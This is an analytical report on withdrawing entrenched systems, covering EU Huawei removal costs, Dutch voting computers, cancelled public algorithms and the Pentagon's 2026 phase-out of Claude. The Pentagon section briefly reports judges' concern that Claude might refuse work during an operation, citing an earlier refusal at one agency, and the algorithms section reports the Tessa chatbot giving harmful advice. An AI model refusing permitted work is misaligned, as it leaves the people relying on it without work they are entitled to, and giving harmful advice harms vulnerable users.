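The European Commission estimated that removing the equipment would cost €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or about €10 billion to €13 billion in total (Huang, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official estimate*, 2026). *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, estimates €30 billion to €40 billion. It also cites a study by KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU that put the telecoms sector's losses at €57 billion. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has argued for years against using Chinese suppliers, has published a much lower figure, but for Germany alone.

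| Estimate from | What it covers | Amount | Who paid for it or produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Mobile networks | €10–13bn | The Commission, which proposed the law |
| GSMA Intelligence | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40bn | Seven groups of operators, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone |
| KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce | Telecoms losses, 2026–2030 | €57bn | The Chamber, which represents Chinese companies, with KPMG |
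| Strand Consult | 5G radio equipment in Germany | €2.5bn | Strand Consult, which names no funder |

GSMA Intelligence's estimate is higher than the Commission's mostly because it covers more. Its central estimate of €35 billion includes €16 billion for fixed networks and for transport networks, which carry traffic between sites. The Commission left both out. For mobile networks alone, GSMA Intelligence's range is €16 billion to €22 billion, still well above the Commission's.

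GSMA Intelligence's method may explain part of the remaining difference. The seven groups each estimated the cost of replacing their own high-risk equipment, and GSMA Intelligence used these estimates to calculate an average cost per connection. For its upper figure, it applied that average to every other operator in the EU, although its own database showed that 71 per cent of the surveyed operators had launched a network with high-risk equipment in the past ten years, against 51 per cent of the others. For its lower figure, it assigned no cost to operators whose recorded suppliers were all low-risk. But it still applied the full average to any operator that had used Huawei at a launch in those ten years, which could include operators that have since switched suppliers. Strand Consult counts only about 30 of the EU's 100 or so 5G networks as still heavily dependent on high-risk suppliers.

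About 46,000 mobile sites in Germany use Huawei's 5G radio equipment, and Strand Consult estimates that replacing it would cost roughly €50,000 a site. The total is €2.3 billion, though Strand Consult gives it as €2.5 billion. It also says that Germany, Italy and Spain together hold over 55 per cent of the EU equipment due for replacement in the next five years. If Germany has the largest share of the three, replacing radio equipment across the EU at the same price would cost less than about €14 billion. This puts Strand Consult much closer to the Commission, whose calculations it considers broadly realistic, than to the operators.

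GSMA Intelligence also expects the remaining suppliers to charge more. Huawei and ZTE hold about 32 per cent of the EU market for mobile network equipment. Without them, Ericsson and Nokia would together hold almost 96 per cent. GSMA Intelligence predicts that mobile equipment would then cost 24 per cent more, using a method that competition authorities apply to mergers. Together with smaller price rises for other equipment, this would add about €8.5 billion to operators' planned investment between 2027 and 2030. Strand Consult replies that Europe makes up only about 12 per cent of world demand for radio equipment, and that prices have generally fallen while the number of big suppliers shrank from more than twenty to a handful. This reply is not conclusive, because prices may have fallen more because of better technology than because of competition, but 24 per cent looks high for a product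 sold on a world market.

None of these organisations is neutral. The seven groups that paid for the GSMA Intelligence study would also have to pay for the new equipment, and a high estimate strengthens their case for more time or public money. The Commission had reason to make its proposal look affordable. In September the chief executives of Deutsche Telekom and 16 other companies wrote a joint letter that quoted the top of the range, "up to €40 billion". The draft without a deadline followed that month, though the letter cannot be the only reason, since Germany and Spain had objected in the spring. The industry and Strand Consult had already disagreed in 2019, when the GSMA gave a figure of €55 billion and Strand Consult one of about $3.5 billion, according to the Ukrainian trade site Mediasat.

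### Gross and incremental cost

An estimate from an interested party can still be correct, so it is better to judge each one by what it counts. GSMA Intelligence's estimate of €30–40 billion is the gross cost of removal, which includes buying and installing all the new equipment. The incremental cost is only the part that operators would not have spent anyway. It is usually much smaller, because operators replace worn-out or obsolete telephone equipment regardless of any law. Mediasat reports that Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank ECIPE, objected to the study on these grounds. GSMA Intelligence wrongly describes its figure as "additional cost for network operators".

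Strand Consult puts the price of a base station, the radio equipment at a mobile mast, at €50,000. If we assume the station lasts ten years, each year of service costs its owner €5,000. In this example, the government orders the station's removal when it is five years old.

| When the owner must replace it | Years of service lost | Gross cost | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5 | €50,000 | €25,000 |
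| Within three years | 2 | €50,000 | €10,000 |
| When it wears out | 0 | €50,000 | €0 |

The gross cost is the same in every row, so it does not show the benefit of a longer deadline. The incremental cost falls to zero if the owner can wait and the new supplier charges the same price. With interest at 5 per cent a year, immediate replacement costs the owner about €28,000 instead of €25,000, because this purchase and every later one come five years sooner.

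GSMA Intelligence counted the price of the new station, which the owner would have bought eventually, but left out the remaining book value of the old equipment, the part of its price that the owner has not yet written off. That book value is the real loss, and in the example it is €25,000, the same as the incremental cost of immediate removal. Adding it to the price of the new station would give €75,000, which is even further from the true cost.

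A network contains stations of every age. Suppose they are spread evenly from new to ten years old, and the operator stops buying Huawei equipment today and has three years to remove the rest. Three in ten stations will wear out within that time anyway. The others each lose up to seven years of service. The average loss across all stations is 2.45 years, or €12,250 per station, about a quarter of the gross cost. If all European equipment fitted this pattern, GSMA Intelligence's central estimate of €35 billion would fall to less than €9 billion.

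The real share could be higher. Much of the Huawei equipment still in use is for 5G, so it is fairly new, and engineers would charge more if every operator needed them in the same three years. Higher equipment prices and disruption to customers are also incremental costs, and the €35 billion includes neither. Even so, the removal test should use the incremental switching cost, and nobody has yet published a careful estimate of it for the whole EU.

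Gross cost still matters to whoever has to fund the replacement. Strand Consult estimates that Deutsche Telekom would need €1.1 billion to replace its Huawei radio equipment in Germany, where it invests about €300 million a year in such equipment. Replacing all of it within three years would take more than the company's entire normal radio equipment budget for that period, even if it would have spent most of the money later anyway. A longer phase-out would ease that problem and reduce the incremental cost, but the security risk would last longer, and none of the four estimates includes a figure for that.

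### Stopping purchases early in Britain and Denmark

On the same assumptions, a Huawei station bought the day before a three-year removal period begins would lose seven years of its ten-year life, at a cost of €35,000, while a station from another supplier would lose none. Each further year of buying Huawei stations should therefore raise the eventual bill, so the cheapest first step is to stop buying them, well before removing any.

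In Denmark, two of the three national mobile networks, TDC and Hutchison, once relied entirely on high-risk suppliers and served about 62 per cent of mobile subscribers. Both changed supplier when they upgraded from 4G to 5G and were buying new equipment anyway. The switch did not delay 5G, according to Strand Consult's separate note on operators' cost claims. In June 2026 the network-testing company OpenSignal ranked Denmark first among 29 European countries, with average download speeds of 226 megabits a second. Denmark's experience shows that a country can replace most of its mobile equipment without ending up with a bad network, though the note gives no figure for what the two companies paid.

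In January 2020 BT, which owns one of Britain's largest mobile networks, told investors that new restrictions on Huawei would cost it about £100 million a year for five years. Strand Consult reports that this was about 2.4 per cent of BT's yearly network investment, and that BT described much of it as planned spending brought forward. BT's figure was therefore close to the gross cost, and BT acknowledged that the incremental cost was lower.

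The British evidence is weaker than Strand Consult suggests, though. Strand Consult says that the actual costs turned out much lower than operators had claimed, but BT's figure cannot establish that because it was a forecast. BT made it when the government was only limiting Huawei's share of the network, before the order that July to remove Huawei from 5G altogether.

Using either country as a guide to the rest is also risky. Operators that switched early may have done so because their equipment was already old, which would make switching cheaper for them than for an operator with new equipment. Vodafone made a similar argument in February 2020. It agreed to remove Huawei from its European core networks, the central systems that route calls and data, within five years for about €200 million. But it refused to speed up the replacement of "modern 4G networks" and warned that being forced to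 would delay 5G. Strand Consult answers that Vodafone would have had to buy most of the new core equipment for 5G anyway.

Vodafone had a fair point about the 4G equipment it already owned in 2020, but that doesn't explain why operators chose Huawei for 5G after the EU had adopted its toolbox. About 58 per cent of German mobile sites now use Huawei's 5G radio equipment, and those later purchases account for all of Strand Consult's €2.5 billion figure. Elsewhere the cost of removal has been falling without a European deadline. Strand Consult puts the EU's overall dependence on high-risk suppliers at about 30 per cent at the start of 2026, down from about 45 per cent a few years earlier, and expects it to be 20 to 25 per cent by the time the law takes effect. An operator that has stopped buying from these suppliers can wait at little cost because its old equipment wears out in the meantime.

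## Voting computers and government algorithms that were withdrawn

Telephone companies that remove Huawei's equipment replace it with another manufacturer's, but the Netherlands replaced its voting computers with paper and pencil. Nearly everyone there voted by computer in 2006, and the whole country has voted on paper since 2008. Governments have also stopped using dozens of algorithms that graded, scored or accused people. These cases are the best evidence that a state can withdraw an automated system and still get the work done.

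### How the Dutch gave up voting computers

*Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) reports that Dutch law has allowed voting machines since 1965 and that the government actively promoted electronic ones from 1994. Municipalities liked them because they could run fewer polling stations and get results sooner. The machines stored votes in memory and kept no paper record, so a recount could only repeat what was stored. The official requirements of 1997 covered power cuts and component failures in detail but did not mention recounts. Only the testing institute, TNO, saw the source code, and its reports were secret. The interior ministry lacked the technical capacity to regulate the machines properly and left suppliers too much control over the standards, according to *Electronic Voting Project Management in the Netherlands*, a case study by the National Democratic Institute,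 an American organisation that supports elections abroad.

In the summer of 2006 the activist Rop Gonggrijp founded a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" and got hold of several machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Nedap's main model served 90 per cent of voters, according to Gonggrijp and Hengeveld's *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*. The group took the machines apart and worked out how the software ran. On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, it showed on national television that anyone with brief access to a machine could swap its program chips and make it count one party's votes as another's. The group also programmed one machine to play chess, to show that these were ordinary computers.

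The campaigners had also found that the machine's display gave off radio signals that a nearby receiver could pick up. An accented letter in one party's name made the display refresh at a different rate, so an eavesdropper could tell when a voter had chosen that party.

The minister had the program chips replaced with ones that nobody could rewrite, put seals on the machines and asked the intelligence service to investigate the radio signals. On the Nedap machines, leaving out the accent solved most of the signal problem. The touch-screen machines from Sdu, the former state printing company, were much worse, because someone outside the polling station might have been able to reconstruct the whole screen from the signals. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended approval of the Sdu machines, which about 10 per cent of voters would have used, including those in Amsterdam. Some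 districts borrowed spare Nedap machines and others went back to paper.

Pieters, in *Combatting electoral traces*, calls the radio signals the crucial issue in the Dutch decision and adds that other countries do not seem to worry about them. Eavesdropping on these signals, unlike tampering, could not change the result of an election. It was probably crucial for legal reasons, since the election law allowed the minister to approve a machine only if it kept votes secret, but no rule required that anyone be able to check the count.

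Two official commissions reported in 2007. One studied past decisions and criticised the government for ignoring early warnings and relying too heavily on outsiders. The other, led by the former minister Frits Korthals Altes and with Jacobs as a member, considered future elections. It recommended a new machine that would print the voter's choice on paper. The voter would check the paper and put it in a ballot box, and a scanner would count the papers. On 27 September, the day this second report came out, the government announced that it would withdraw the regulation under which it approved voting machines. Four days later, a court in Amsterdam cancelled the approval of every Nedap machine, in a case that the campaigners had brought that March, according to NDI's *Netherlands*. The regulation lapsed on 21 October.

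The commission had therefore proposed a replacement, and the government tried to build one. Engineers made a prototype printer with a metal shield to block the radio signals, but it weighed almost 100 kilograms, and officials would have had to test thousands of printers one by one. The government gave up in May 2008. According to IT World Canada, the ministry said new equipment would need a large investment and would add too little to voting by paper and pencil. Parliament then rejected a last proposal to have poll workers type the paper votes into a machine.

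The Netherlands withdrew approval for its voting machines before it had a replacement, so when the printer project failed, the country was left with paper ballots. The Post Office, by contrast, still had Horizon running when its replacement projects failed, so it kept using the system.

### Eighteen years of paper

Paper voting seemed temporary in 2008, when *E-Voting in the Netherlands* described it as lasting at least until someone had designed, approved and built a whole new system, which nobody has done. In June 2016 the lower house of parliament voted down a bill to bring back electronic voting, according to an update to a post on the personal blog cyberwar.nl (2015). Before the 2017 election, the minister ordered officials to report the results by telephone instead of by computer because he feared hacking, NL Times (2017) reported.

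The Netherlands has not reintroduced even electronic counting. A cost-benefit study found that it would save only a little money, and only in particular circumstances, according to the Dutch interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Machine counts are harder for the public to follow, so officials would still have to check them by hand. Current ballot papers are also too large for the machines, and trials of electronic counting cannot start without a smaller one. The ministry, the Electoral Council and two municipal associations hope to have it ready for the 2029 European election, according to their *Stand van zaken Verkiezingsagenda 2030* (2026).

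Adding up the totals is automated again. Since August 2025 the law has required officials to use software to calculate the results from the hand counts. The Kiesraad (2026), the Electoral Council, reported that this requirement was introduced smoothly and without irregularities. The Netherlands has not brought back computers for casting or counting votes, so paper ballots still allow a recount if the software goes wrong.

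Voting on paper has drawbacks. About 100,000 people help to run each Dutch election. In a January 2026 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), one member of parliament blamed the huge ballot papers for mistakes, long counts and frustration. Another cited the municipalities' complaint that central government covers only 40 per cent of the ordinary cost of elections and leaves them €70 million short, which implies a total of roughly €117 million. Voting computers also need polling stations and staff, so most of that cost would probably remain, and the extra cost of paper is an unknown fraction of the total.

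### Why it worked

Voting machines had been widespread for little more than a decade, so the older method had survived. In November 2006 whole districts could return to paper at three weeks' notice because people still knew how to print the ballots and run the count.

Elections are also infrequent, so the government could withdraw the machines after one and have time to prepare for the next. Municipalities could use only machines that the ministry had approved, so cancelling the approval removed the machines everywhere at once, without hundreds of separate decisions.

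The suppliers had little power to prevent these withdrawals. Nedap owned its source code and refused to publish it, which would have made it much harder for another company to take over its machines, but a government that returns to paper does not need the code. Owning software can delay its replacement for years, as it did at the Post Office, but it gives the owner no power over a customer who wants to stop using that kind of software altogether.

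Some countries have withdrawn voting computers despite the money already spent on them. Ireland bought enough Nedap voting machines for the entire country, tried them in a few constituencies in 2002, shelved them in 2004 and later scrapped them. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that using Nedap machines had been unconstitutional because ordinary citizens could not verify the count.

Belgium, by contrast, has chosen to keep electronic voting. Its current system will become unusable from early 2027 unless the government extends its life, according to news.belgium.be's *Verkiezingen*. In April 2026 ministers agreed to invite bids for a new electronic system, news.belgium.be reported. The Belgian machines produce a paper record of each vote, so they don't have the fault that the Dutch campaigners attacked first. Belgium may be keeping electronic voting because it is satisfied with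 it, so the decision does not show that the country would be unable to go back to paper.

### Studies of cancelled algorithms

Elections are unusual, so it helps to look at a wider range of systems. The largest collection is in *Automating Public Services* by Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), which lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found these by asking experts in each country for examples and searching news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people.

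Only 31 of the 61 systems had been in regular use. Public bodies dropped another 9 after a trial and 3 during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that came before any known use. About half of the collection therefore consists of decisions not to adopt a system, which provide little evidence about entrenchment because the older way of working had never stopped.

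Most cancellations had more than one cause. In 31 cases the public body doubted that the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Nine of the legal actions were city ordinances and the other ten were court challenges. Eight of the court challenges succeeded, one was still undecided, and the last ended when the authority dropped the system before the court could review it.

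Redden and her colleagues collected only cancelled systems, so their study is good evidence of what prompts a withdrawal but cannot show how often critical reporting or a lawsuit leads to one. Critical reporting was involved in 24 of the cancellations. If journalists had criticised 50 public algorithms in these countries, nearly half of those would have been cancelled, but if they had criticised 1,000, the share would be 2.4 per cent. Nobody knows the true number, since few governments publish a register of the algorithms they use.

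Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, partly fixed this problem by including campaigns that failed. They examined 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, and found that 24 of the systems had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. The 60 per cent abandoned can't be treated as a general success rate, because the researchers chose campaigns with plenty of public documentation, which favours well-known ones, and counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. One such product was PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and a month later the company, which had contracts with dozens of other American cities, changed its name to Geolitica.

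Among these cases, chatbots and other stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than algorithms on which other procedures depended. Consumer products were also withdrawn faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know that an algorithm was involved. Court challenges took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice to reach a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' home care.

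Both studies mostly concern scoring systems and simple rules from before 2024, and Johnson and her colleagues warn that their account may not fit newer generative AI. Withdrawing a system that does an official's whole job would leave much more work for people to take over than withdrawing one that only ranks cases, because officials who decide the ranked cases still do most of the work.

### Four days in England, four years in Australia

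England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm was withdrawn faster than almost any other official system. The pandemic had closed schools and cancelled that summer's exams, so teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have got. Ofqual, the exam regulator, feared that teachers would be too generous and used an algorithm to adjust their estimates to each school's past results. A strong pupil at a school with weak results could lose a grade or more. Pupils received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on 13 August and protested in the streets. On 17 August the government abandoned the algorithm, and the exam boards reissued the grades using the teachers' estimates.

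They could do so in days because they already had those estimates, which the algorithm had used as input. The harm was also easy to see, because hundreds of thousands of families learned the results on the same morning and any pupil could compare the grade with the teacher's estimate.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, began in 2016 and ran for nearly four years. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June. Robodebt would spread her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim, when she had earned nothing. She would then receive a bill and have to prove that she did not owe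 the money.

Official reviews, press reports and campaigners had all pointed out the errors well before the scheme ended, according to Redden and colleagues. It took successful legal challenges to stop it, and in 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million.

Officials had checked such discrepancies themselves before 2016, and Australia could have stopped Robodebt at any time and gone on paying benefits, so a missing fallback cannot explain the delay. The difference was in who the errors harmed. Robodebt brought in money for the government, and the people it wrongly billed were mostly poor and each dealt with their letters alone. The Post Office had a similar reason to keep Horizon while sub-postmasters were covering the false shortfalls it reported. A surviving fallback makes withdrawal possible, but whoever controls the system must also want to withdraw it or face a court that can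 order them to.

### What took over the work

An organization can drop an algorithm and still automate the task. Epic, an American hospital software supplier, responded to criticism of its sepsis prediction program by rebuilding it with different inputs and a different target. Johnson and colleagues class this as repair, but it is a replacement in the terms used here. The cases below went further than replacement.

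| System withdrawn | What happened to the work | Did the older way return? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting computers | Voters use paper and officials count by hand, with software for the totals | Yes, for voting and counting |
| England's exam algorithm | Exam boards used teachers' estimates | No, but the estimates were ready |
| Michigan's automated findings of benefit fraud | Staff decide, as a 2017 state law requires | Yes |
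| Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care | Officials had to develop a new process | Only with new preparation, such as training assessors |
| Tessa, an American charity's chatbot for people with eating disorders | The charity had already dismissed its hotline staff | Not through switching off the chatbot |

Michigan's benefits system wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state could return the decisions to its staff because the benefits office still employed people who knew the rules. In Arkansas, an algorithm took over from nurses the task of assessing how many hours of help a disabled person needed. After the courts ruled against the algorithm, officials had to find another method quickly and lacked trained assessors.

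The National Eating Disorders Association easily withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, once users showed that it was giving harmful advice, because nothing else depended on the program. But the association had dismissed its hotline staff shortly before, so callers could not simply go back to them. Johnson and her colleagues advise organisations to plan and budget for a backup while an algorithm is still in use. For Tessa, that would have meant paying hotline staff whom the chatbot seemed to have made unnecessary.

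## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense spent a little over seven months of 2026 removing Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, while its staff were using Claude to help fight a war with Iran. Unlike the charity that switched off Tessa, the Pentagon had substitutes, because OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI sold similar models. This is the best-documented removal of a leading AI model from a critical institution. However, much of the record comes from unnamed officials and contractors, and most of the people who have spoken openly took a side in the dispute that led to the removal.

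### How Claude became embedded

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

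Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, Military Times reported in March 2026. It was also the only one until shortly before then, according to *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, by Manson and Eastland. Newcomers in Arthur's model can choose between two technologies, but an office that wanted AI on a classified network could only choose Claude. It therefore built its tools around Claude, and each new tool made it more expensive to change suppliers later.

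The most important of these tools was Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the data company Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to find satellite images and drone footage. According to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, Claude and other language models helped identify possible targets in this material, and officials often used Claude to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

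The military used Claude mainly to sift intelligence reports, according to a source in the CBS News article *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day. He said a person was still involved, but AI was doing work that used to take days.

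Maven also contained prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (automated series of tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt written for one model often works less well on another, so replacing Claude meant connecting a new model and also testing and rewriting the prompts. One of Military Times' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

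### The dispute and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human involvement. Defence officials replied that the law already forbids such surveillance and that internal policy restricts such weapons. They did not want a supplier to be able to veto military decisions.

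The department offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said the wording would let the military disregard the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign companies such as Huawei, and promised "a seamless transition". Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic* reports that a senior official had told Axios earlier that week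 that disentangling Claude would be extremely painful. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The designation became formal on 3 March.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline then in force |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth order the phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gives all units 180 days | 2 September |
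| 26 March | A judge in California temporarily blocks the government's ban | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a second memo with a new 180-day period | 29 September |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic | 29 September |
| 10 September | The department says about 90% of the move is complete | 29 September |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the department | 29 September |
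| 5 October | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | Passed |

The BBC could not establish why the department had missed its August date. Most of the delay came from the second memo, which restarted the time allowed for removal. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained this memo, which was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that the judge had delayed her March order by seven days to allow an appeal. Those seven days ended on 2 April. Davies probably wanted a removal order that did not depend on the designation the judge had just blocked.

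The two courts reached opposite results because the department had designated Anthropic under two different laws. One, a military procurement law, concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The appeals court held that this law lets the department exclude a supplier without showing that the supplier had hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

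Two of the three appeal judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. They relied partly on its refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident, because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

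Neither case could have forced the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier, but she struck down the wider punishment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would rehear the case.

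### What made the move slow

Some civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, and staff at the Treasury had lost access by the end of the following week. Several of these agencies offered Claude as a tool that administrators could block, but the Pentagon had other software that depended on it. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in March that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

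Besides the prompts and workflows in Maven, the department's own developers had built agents to search large amounts of data. The developers told Military Times that they would lose these agents if they moved to another supplier. AI coding tools could help rebuild them, but the order also took away Claude Code, the tool Pentagon developers knew best.

Any replacement then had to pass security checks before an office could use it for classified work. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, forecast that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

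The department already had a procedure for testing new models. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so each new version has to replace the old one completely. Before approving a version, the department and its cloud suppliers gave it prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with people's answers and baseline results. Changing supplier involved more than testing and replacing a model, but the department had been replacing models since it first used Claude.

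The whole removal took less time than Saunders had forecast for certification alone. This may be partly because rivals had a head start. xAI had signed an agreement covering classified systems before the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, and OpenAI announced one that same night, as CBS News reported in *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Adding a new model to an approved platform may also require less checking than approving a whole new system. It is also possible that the department shortened its checks, saving time but accepting more risk. The public evidence is not enough to determine which of these mattered most.

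Many users did not want to switch from Claude. One contractor told Military Times that Claude was "the best" and that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that staff were obeying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. A Pentagon technologist said that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude.

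Others delayed because they expected the ban to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement within the six months. Suppose that an early move costs an office $100,000, that a last-minute rush costs $130,000, and that the office does not have to move at all if the two sides settle. If *p* is the chance of a settlement, waiting costs on average

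130,000 × (1 − *p*),

which is less than 100,000 whenever *p* is above about 23 per cent. These figures are invented, but the officials' hopes had some basis. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Pierson observed that people back whatever they expect to last, and many officials did not expect this ban to last.

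Davies could grant exemptions, but only for critical work with "no viable alternative", and a unit had to submit a plan for managing the risk. She told officials to start the removal with the systems behind the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). If the department followed that sequence, it had to do some of its most delicate work first.

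Contractors also had to find Claude before they could remove it. Some had built it into products, and others had used it to write code. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who advises contractors, doubted that most could certify that their whole supply chain was free of Anthropic, because even open-source code might have come from the company. In July, different offices were still sending contractors materially different certification demands, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). The department's statement that it has stopped using Claude is therefore easier to believe than a similar claim about all its suppliers would be.

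The move was easier because Anthropic could not shut down or alter a model it had already delivered to the department or a contractor, and because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude running until the replacement worked, unlike customers who lost access to two newer Anthropic models under an export-control order in June.

### Conflicting accounts

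Officials and the people who spoke anonymously disagree about how smoothly the move went and when it finished.

| Question | Pentagon officials | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Was the move smooth? | Michael said in September that it had "been great" | Staff and contractors described lost agents and slower work in March |
| How much had moved? | Michael said "over 90%" in August and "about 90%" on 10 September | The BBC's sources said Claude was still in wide use in the week before 5 October |
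| When did Maven move? | Michael said "months" before 10 September | The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and gave no date for its removal |
| Which model did users prefer? | Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT | A contractor said in March that Claude was the best |

The August figure comes from Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* and the September one from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael was probably speaking loosely, since the figures taken literally would mean that the department made no progress for several weeks. Neither article says whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, so the last 10 per cent could have included some of the heaviest users.

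His claim about Maven is plausible, with limits. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. If both reports are right, Maven probably moved off Claude in June or July. Some offices could have kept using older Claude workflows after the main platform switched. Using Claude in late September would not have broken the department's 29 September deadline.

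Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, instead told the BBC that the slow removal showed such systems were "not just plug and play", and that Claude's place inside Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly. That explains the months before Maven moved, but it explains September less well if Michael's account is true. One of the BBC's sources also said that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. Some of the late use may therefore have involved a model the department adopted after ordering Anthropic out.

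The two opinions on which model was better were given six months apart, and the rival models had improved in between. Nobody quoted in either report had run a controlled comparison. If Michael is right about Maven's users, their attachment to Claude was real in March but ended once they tried a newer competitor. It would then be a much smaller obstacle than typists' attachment to QWERTY.

The final statement settles very little of this, because it gives no date, cost or list of systems. "The Department of War has ceased the use of Anthropic products," a spokesperson told MeriTalk, using the administration's new name for the department. If the statement was accurate on 5 October, the phase-out took at most 220 days and ended no more than 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline.

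### The lesson about one supplier

Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any supplier can fall behind. The department now uses several. He said Maven's users found Grok much faster than the others, so different models could suit different missions.

To avoid dependence this way, the department has to keep at least two models approved for the same work and test important prompts on both. Otherwise, even with a second supplier under contract, switching still takes months of rebuilding and certification. The extra testing costs more. If three suppliers each release four models a year, the department has twelve to test instead of four. For an office that suddenly has to change supplier, this will probably cost less than switching without it, but for an office with an easily replaced chatbot it may not.

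A second supplier protects only against problems that the first does not share. Suppose that in any year each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable for reasons of its own, and that there is a separate 2 per cent chance of something that stops all of them, such as a security flaw common to every language model. The chance of having no model at some point in the year is about 12 per cent with one supplier, 3 per cent with two and 2.1 per cent with three, assuming that any failures overlap. Adding suppliers cannot bring it below 2 per cent, so the department also needs a fallback that is not a language model.

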